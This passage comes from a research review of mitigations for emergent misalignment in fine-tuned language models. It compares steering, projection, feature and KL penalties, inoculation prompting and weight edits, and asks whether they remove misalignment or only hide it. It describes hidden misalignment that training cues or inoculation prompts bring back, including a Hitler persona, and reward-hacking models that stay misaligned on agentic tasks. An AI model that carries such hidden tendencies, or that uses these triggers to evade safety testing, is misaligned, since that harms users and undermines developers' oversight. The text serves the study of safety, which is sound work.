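| Along a random direction of the same size | 15.5% to 19.4% |

Steering away from the persona during training roughly doubled misalignment. The increase was 23 to 27 percentage points in every run, so this is one of the better replicated results on mitigations. The random controls strengthen it, because disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction seems to reduce misalignment somewhat.

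As the toy model predicts, training compensates for the subtraction by strengthening the persona, and the extra strength stays in the weights. Drake and Eberstadt give essentially this explanation and call their result the mirror image of preventative steering.

The effect of dose supports the compensation explanation. In the first of the three training series, misalignment rose almost linearly, from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength. In the toy model, the persona also grows in proportion to the amount subtracted. The closeness of the match is probably luck, because a misalignment rate needn't track the persona's strength so closely, but we would expect a steady rise if the model is compensating.

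Kaczér and colleagues steered a model of the same size and family towards an evil persona during training on bad medical advice, and misalignment almost vanished. The two groups used different medical datasets, persona directions and fine-tuning methods, but the effect was in the expected direction in each case.

In one experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered towards the persona while training the 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code. This produced no more misalignment than steering along a random direction. They conclude that pushing a model along the persona direction during training can't install broad misalignment, and that such misalignment must depend on the structure of the weight changes. The result doesn't support conclusions this strong. Steering towards the persona supplies a shift that training would otherwise have to produce by changing the weights, so we would expect it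 to install no misalignment. Insecure code also hardly misaligns a model of this size even without steering.

### Whether removing the direction backfires on overt data

Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the reversal that removing the persona direction works when the persona is a shortcut to a covert task, such as writing insecure code. They say it can backfire on overt data, such as bad medical advice, where the persona is one part of a solution spread over many directions. If they are right, a developer would have to know what kind of harm the data contains before choosing a defence, and the wrong choice could double the misalignment.

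Their evidence for the rule is a comparison between two experiments that differ in at least four ways:

| | Projection that worked | Steering that backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Operation during training | Delete the persona component | Subtract a fixed amount of the persona |
| Training data | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
| Fine-tuning method | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
| Model size | 32 billion | 7 billion |

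Any of these differences, or some combination, could be responsible. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the reversal to the data, but other studies have successfully blocked the persona on overtly harmful data. Nadaf's projection eliminated broad misalignment from bad financial and sports advice, and the penalty in *BLOCK-EM* greatly reduced it on datasets that were mostly bad advice. Overt harm is therefore not enough to make such a defence backfire. Model size is also an unlikely cause, since *BLOCK-EM* worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

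Nadaf replies that projection and signed steering are different operations. For a persona direction $v$ of length 1, projection and steering away by an amount $s$ leave the following components along $v$:

$$v\cdot h_{\text{proj}} = 0, \qquad v\cdot h_{\text{steer}} = v\cdot h - s.$$

Suppose the component starts at 3 and fitting the data requires 5. Steering with $s = 4$ lowers it to -1. Training can still reach 5 by raising the original component to 9, where it remains once the steering stops. Steering away therefore creates pressure to strengthen the persona. Projection removes that pressure because it keeps the component at 0 whatever the weights do, so raising the original component gains nothing.

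Projection also avoids sign errors, because replacing $v$ with $-v$ gives the same result. With steering, the sign determines whether misalignment disappears or doubles.

This convincingly explains how the two operations could have opposite effects, but Nadaf goes further and says the operation must be the cause. That argument rests on Drake and Eberstadt's projection test on medical advice, in which misalignment fell. Because they ran the test on a finished model, whose weights had no chance to compensate, it does not show what projection would do during such a training run.

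Drake and Eberstadt's own explanation has a different weakness. If the harmful solution is spread over many directions, blocking one should achieve little, because training can use the others. Chen and colleagues saw something like this. When they penalized changes along a trait direction, Nadaf reports, the model came to represent the trait along other directions instead. Such rerouting would explain why a defence fails, but it doesn't by itself explain why one doubles the misalignment. Compensation for a subtracted vector does explain the doubling.

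The operation is therefore the most likely cause of the reversal. Full fine-tuning may also contribute, because it gives a model many more ways around a blocked direction than LoRA, which Nadaf's projection and the main *BLOCK-EM* experiments used. The evidence supports the warning against steering away from the persona, but not extending that warning to projection.

One more set of runs would largely settle the dispute. Drake and Eberstadt already have the 7-billion-parameter model, the medical data, the persona direction and three unsteered baselines. They could repeat full fine-tuning with the direction projected out at the layers where they had subtracted it, run a comparison with a random projection, and switch off both projections before testing. Misalignment well below 24% would support Nadaf. A rise like the one under steering would support their own rule, and a nearly unchanged rate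 would suggest that the model had become misaligned in some other way. The runs should also measure bad medical advice separately, since Nadaf's projection eliminated the narrow task along with the broad misalignment.

A companion experiment could steer the 32-billion-parameter model away from the persona while training it on insecure code with LoRA. If compensation is the cause, misalignment should rise there too, even though the data are covert.

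## Tests of whether the misalignment was removed or hidden

Most of the results so far come from asking a model ordinary questions once, soon after training. A low rate of misaligned answers at that point could mean that the model never became malicious, or that the malice would appear after a little more training or with a differently worded prompt. To find out which, researchers take a model on which a mitigation seems to have worked and train it for longer, lift the constraint, alter the prompts or add the persona back into the activations.

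### Training for longer

The penalty in *BLOCK-EM*, which stops 20 features at layer 20 of a Llama model from growing, removed most broad misalignment during one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the penalty on, misalignment gradually returned, including at high penalty strengths. They considered three explanations:

- **Drifting features.** The penalty relies on a sparse autoencoder made for the original model. If fine-tuning changes what its features stand for, the penalty may end up guarding the wrong ones.
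- **Incomplete coverage.** Layer 20 may contain other directions that lead to misalignment, which the earlier layers can learn to use.
- **Bypass in later layers.** The penalty's gradient reaches only layers 1 to 20, so layers 21 to 32 could learn to produce misalignment by themselves.

To test for a bypass, the long training was repeated with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't depend on changes in those layers.

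They then gave the same prompts to the original model and to one in which misalignment had returned, and copied activations from the first into the second (patching). Copying activations at the prompt's tokens reduced misalignment much more when done in early layers than in late ones. Copying layer 20's output at each token of the answer eliminated misalignment without increasing incoherent answers or refusals. The later layers evidently don't produce misalignment unless they receive something abnormal from layer 20 or below.

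The evidence that the features did not drift is weaker. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 accurately after long training, but a feature's effect on behaviour can change even if the feature still helps with reconstruction.

Incomplete coverage has some direct support. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned, and found new features at layer 20 that could steer it. When they penalized the old and new features together, misalignment stayed lower throughout another long run. This comparison is not quite fair, because their other experiments show that penalizing more features generally reduces misalignment more. A better control would have added the same number of features chosen another way. Still, incomplete coverage fits the test results best, and the toy model predicts it when there is a second harmful route.

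By contrast, Nadaf's projection in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* still worked after a second pass through the data. It deletes directions at three layers instead of penalizing features at one, which may leave fewer ways around it. But it also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so there was little bad behaviour left to generalize. A projection that let the model learn the narrow task would face a harder test.

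### Lifting the constraint

The penalty and the projection both stayed on during these longer runs. A company can't rely on them staying on, because someone may later fine-tune the model without them. In the closest test of this, run by Soligo and colleagues and described by Kaczér and colleagues, misalignment became general again soon after the KL penalty ended.

In the toy model, the effect of removing a KL penalty depends on which prompts the developer computed it on. A penalty on the training prompts stops the fit halfway, so when it is removed, $p$ continues to its usual 0.3. With a penalty on unrelated prompts, the model learns only the dedicated skill ($q = 1$). The loss is then already zero, so removing the penalty should change nothing.

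A real fine-tune never reaches zero loss, so more training can always reduce the loss a little. If the penalized run had stopped at $q = 0.9$, further training without the penalty would raise $p$ to only 0.03, a tenth of its usual value. A quick and complete return of misalignment would therefore need another explanation. One candidate is that the narrow solution is the less stable one in real networks, as Soligo and colleagues found.

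Training on harmful data misaligns even a model that has never seen such data, so the return of misalignment under this training doesn't prove that it was there all along. A better test is whether a treated model becomes misaligned faster than a fresh one. Even a successful correction may not last, since the models in *An Emergent Mirage* went through repeated cycles of misalignment and correction. The KL result shows that the penalty doesn't protect the model after it is removed, but not that the model was secretly misaligned while the penalty was on.

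### Prompts that resemble the training data

Dubiński and colleagues tested models that looked safe on the standard questions by adding cues from the training data to the prompts. They found misalignment that appears only when such cues are present, which they call conditional misalignment. It is still broad when it appears. With a coding cue, for instance, the models gave harmful or extreme answers to questions unrelated to code.

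| Training | Model | Standard questions | Questions with training cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | About 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in good chat examples hid the most misalignment. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, but its rate with a coding-style prompt was 25.0%. Cutting the insecure share to 20% lowered the rate under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. This is probably because training on good chat discourages the persona in chat but not in code, so a model that shows the persona only around code fits both kinds of data.

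Misalignment can be hidden even when the harmful and harmless training examples have the same format. In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and only those containing fish were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. On three questions reworded to mention the sea or fish, 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on a general test of truthfulness did not fall, so that test would not have exposed the problem either.

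This is a concern for interleaving, which gave the best overall results in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. Their added examples share the chat format of the harmful data, but the recipe experiment suggests that a model can tell the two apart by topic alone. Nobody appears to have tested the interleaved models on, for example, unrelated questions that use medical language.

Fine-tuning on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the misalignment rate with a coding prompt, 0.41%, was still ten times the rate with standard prompts. But that is only about 10 of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three models), compared with about one for the standard prompts. Later training seems to have removed nearly all the misalignment under both kinds of prompt.

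MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case, a reward-hacking model, with less encouraging results. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced the model's misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tasks, where the model acts over many steps.

GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for teaching showed a malicious character when prompts resembled the teaching material, while those trained on secure code did not. This complicates the explanation based on intent. In GPT-4o the effect appeared at a rate of only 0.3%, so an innocent framing does seem to prevent most of the misalignment in that model.

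### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation makes the special prompt a cue for misalignment, because the prompt accompanies every harmful example. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. The models behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts, up to 31% of the time under the worst one. The same harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

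A second experiment used data that teach GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question comes with a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers to such questions. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. Some prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also brought the persona back.

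These results varied with both the random seed and the wording of the inoculation prompt. Under one loosely related prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although only the seed differed. A second inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, except under prompts very close to the inoculation prompt itself. Two examples aren't enough to show how to choose a safe wording.

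The prompts that best prevent emergent misalignment may also be the strongest triggers for it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small study by Bejjani that found this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. We would expect this trade-off if a prompt works by giving the model something to attach the behaviour to.

In the insecure-code and Hitler experiments, the models trained on answers they hadn't written. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on its own answers (on-policy training), and often on its reasoning too. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of each difference with a dataset of confident wrong answers to trivia questions.

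GPT-4.1 was less misaligned after training on its own wrong answers (on-policy data) than after training on those of another model, Qwen3-32B. Under the exact inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time with on-policy data and 21.6% with Qwen3-32B's answers. Under related or opposite prompts, the on-policy version showed no misalignment. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

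In a finer comparison, conditional misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable under the model being trained. This agrees with the formula from Wichers and colleagues, since the prompted model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway.

Adding reasoning to the training data seems to explain only a small part of the drop in misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% in the original set-up and 3.1% when the training data included reasoning. Training on the same new answers without the reasoning gave 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for about three percentage points, and most of the drop came from something else about the new data.

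Both differences may help explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. However, Anthropic measured the benefit without the inoculation prompt, so its result doesn't rule out conditional misalignment. When Anthropic instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and trained on those episodes, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tasks.

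### Predicting which prompts bring it back

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked at the model's activations in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, because similar wording is a poor guide to which prompts bring the misalignment back. They trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, using an inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

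For each test prompt $t$ and question $q$, they recorded the activations $h(q,t)$ at one layer, just before the model began its answer. They compared these with $\mu$, the average over the inoculated training examples:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu\big).$$

Here $Q$ is a set of questions kept separate from those used to measure misalignment. A high $a_t$ means the prompt puts the model into a state like the one it was in during training. The table gives the rank correlation of this score, and of ordinary text similarity, with how often each prompt brought the behaviour back. The second behaviour is writing in capital letters, which is harmless.

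| Behaviour | Model size | Activations | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | -0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | -0.19 |

The activations are clearly the better predictor, but the correlation probably has more than one cause. Some of the test prompts openly ask for bad advice, which could make any obedient model act misaligned and also produce activations like those from an "evil" prompt. A stricter test would check whether the activations predict how much more misaligned the inoculated model is than the original under the same prompt. Kwon and colleagues also note that they did not intervene on the activations, so the similarity may not cause the misbehaviour.

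The score could still save a developer time, because it can rank candidate prompts without sampling and judging answers to each. But it requires a reference state for comparison. A developer who wrote the inoculation prompt has one, while a company that diluted a customer's data without knowing what was wrong with the data does not.

Early stopping has done fairly well in tests with unusual prompts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that adversarial prompts brought back some misalignment in models stopped early, but at rates comparable to those in models trained on secure code. Without that comparison, the result would have suggested that early stopping had only hidden the misalignment.

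### Editing the weights after training

A developer could also train normally and then try to remove the persona from the weights. Nadaf tried three such edits, and none worked. The tests measured the misalignment margin on fixed answers, not what the edited models wrote.

The first edit tried to separate a standing tendency to be bad from the ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf took the direction for the tendency, removed what it shared with the direction for the ability, and deleted the remainder from the original model. A selective edit should have lowered the misalignment margin more than the margin for portraying bad characters. Instead, the misalignment margin fell by 0.23 and the portrayal margin by 0.46, although the difference is within the noise.

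The second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. That component made up only about 0.3% of each change, and removing it never clearly reduced misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behaviour.

For the third, Nadaf edited six matrices in the original model so that they could no longer write along the persona directions $U$:

$$W \leftarrow (I - UU^{\top})\,W.$$

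Nadaf then ran a re-injection test, adding increasing amounts of the persona to the activations and recording the smallest dose that raised the margin by a set amount. If the edit had removed the tendency, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than the unedited model or responded less steeply. Both models reached the threshold at a dose of 15% of the typical activation size, and the edited model's response was 1.21 times as steep. Adding a random direction never raised the margin enough to reach the threshold.

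Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the tendency without removing it, but the re-injection test was almost certain to give this result. The edit stops six matrices from writing the persona, but the injection adds it back, and the layers that respond to it are unchanged. The model had also never been fine-tuned on harmful data, so it had no acquired misalignment to remove.

In a more informative follow-up measurement, Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model and found that about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. Other parts of the network were evidently still supplying it.

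Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt similar to inoculation prompts. The margin then crossed the threshold according to the paper's main text, but not according to its appendix, so this result isn't evidence that the misalignment was removed or that it was hidden.

All three edits used persona directions taken from the activations. These overlap little with the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights (the "write core"), and Nadaf has not tried editing the write core after training. The failures therefore rule out only one way of choosing which directions to cut, and another might work better.

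Correcting the activations while the model answers has worked better in some cases. Projection removed only 36% of the misalignment from Nadaf's finished model and about half from the model Drake and Eberstadt tested. When they projected at every layer instead of a band of layers, the misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 3.1%, but the answers became less coherent.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steers misaligned models away from single features found with a sparse autoencoder. Steering with one feature in Google's Gemma 2 brought the misalignment rate close to 1% in models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. But the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to correct it across these subjects, so a developer has to test whether each feature can repair a model. Steering doesn't change the weights, so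 the misalignment returns as soon as someone runs the model without it.

### Gaps in the testing

Few mitigations have faced more than one of these tests. A dash marks a test that nobody appears to have published:

| Mitigation | Longer training | Training after the constraint ends | Prompts with training cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature penalty (*BLOCK-EM*) | Misalignment returns | – | – |
| Persona projection (Nadaf) | Holds for a second pass | – | – |
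| Persona-orthogonal fine-tuning (Drake and Eberstadt) | – | – | – |
| KL penalty | Results improve | Misalignment returns | – |
| Preventative steering | – | – | – |
| Mixing in good data | – | – | Misalignment appears |
| Inoculation prompting | – | – | Misalignment appears |

Drake and Eberstadt's persona-orthogonal fine-tuning particularly needs testing because it blocks only a single direction. That probably leaves a model more other ways to become misaligned than penalizing 20 features does, and penalizing 20 features was not enough in *BLOCK-EM*.

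Preventative steering applies the same vector to every training example, so the vector could become a cue, as an inoculation prompt does. One test is to add the vector to both the treated model and the original after training and see whether the treated model responds more strongly.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a similar test on a model fully fine-tuned on insecure code. They added the persona direction to its activations, and at most 0.25% of its answers were misaligned at any strength. But an assistant model that they expected to respond to the added direction didn't respond either, so the test can't show whether full fine-tuning had left any misalignment hidden.

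### What a sufficient test would contain

A sufficient test would apply several of these changes to the same model and compare it each time with two others, the original model and one fine-tuned on a harmless version of the data. Without them, it is easy to mistake the ordinary effects of a strange prompt or a strong push for hidden misalignment. The test would need at least four parts:

1. Ask unrelated questions in the style and subject of the training data, and under prompts that resemble any inoculation prompt. Include agentic tasks as well as chat.
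2. Switch the mitigation off and continue training, once on harmless data and once on the harmful data. Misalignment that appears after harmless training, or sooner than in a fresh model given the same harmful data, would suggest that the mitigation had hidden something.
3. Inject the persona at increasing doses. The original model will respond at some dose, so the warning sign is a treated model that responds at a lower one.
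4. Score different kinds of misbehaviour separately, along with coherence, refusals and ability. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues already does this and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control.

Such a test also needs many answers. If a model misbehaves 0.41% of the time under some prompt, a developer needs about 730 answers to that prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Finding the right cues is harder, because nobody can try every prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the data would guess them. Passing the test would therefore make hidden misalignment less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

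### When hiding it is still an improvement

Misalignment that appears only in some contexts usually does less harm than misalignment that appears everywhere, and the mitigations often lower the rate in those contexts too. Dubiński and colleagues cite rates of 20% on ordinary questions and 65% on coding-style ones for GPT-4o trained only on insecure code. When 80% of the training data was good chat, the rates were 22.3% on coding-style questions and below 0.4% on ordinary ones. If one prompt in twenty looked like code, the overall rate would be about 22% for the first model and at most 1.5% for the second. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts.

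With the inoculation prompt present, however, the inoculated models in the Hitler experiment claimed to be Hitler far more often than models trained without inoculation. Someone who knew the prompt could exploit it to trigger this behavior.

The benefit also depends on what the developer does with the test results. A developer would probably not release a model that misbehaves on a fifth of ordinary questions, but might release one that misbehaves on 0.4% of them. If the developer then sold that model as a coding assistant, most prompts could contain the cue, and customers would see misbehavior at a rate closer to 22%.
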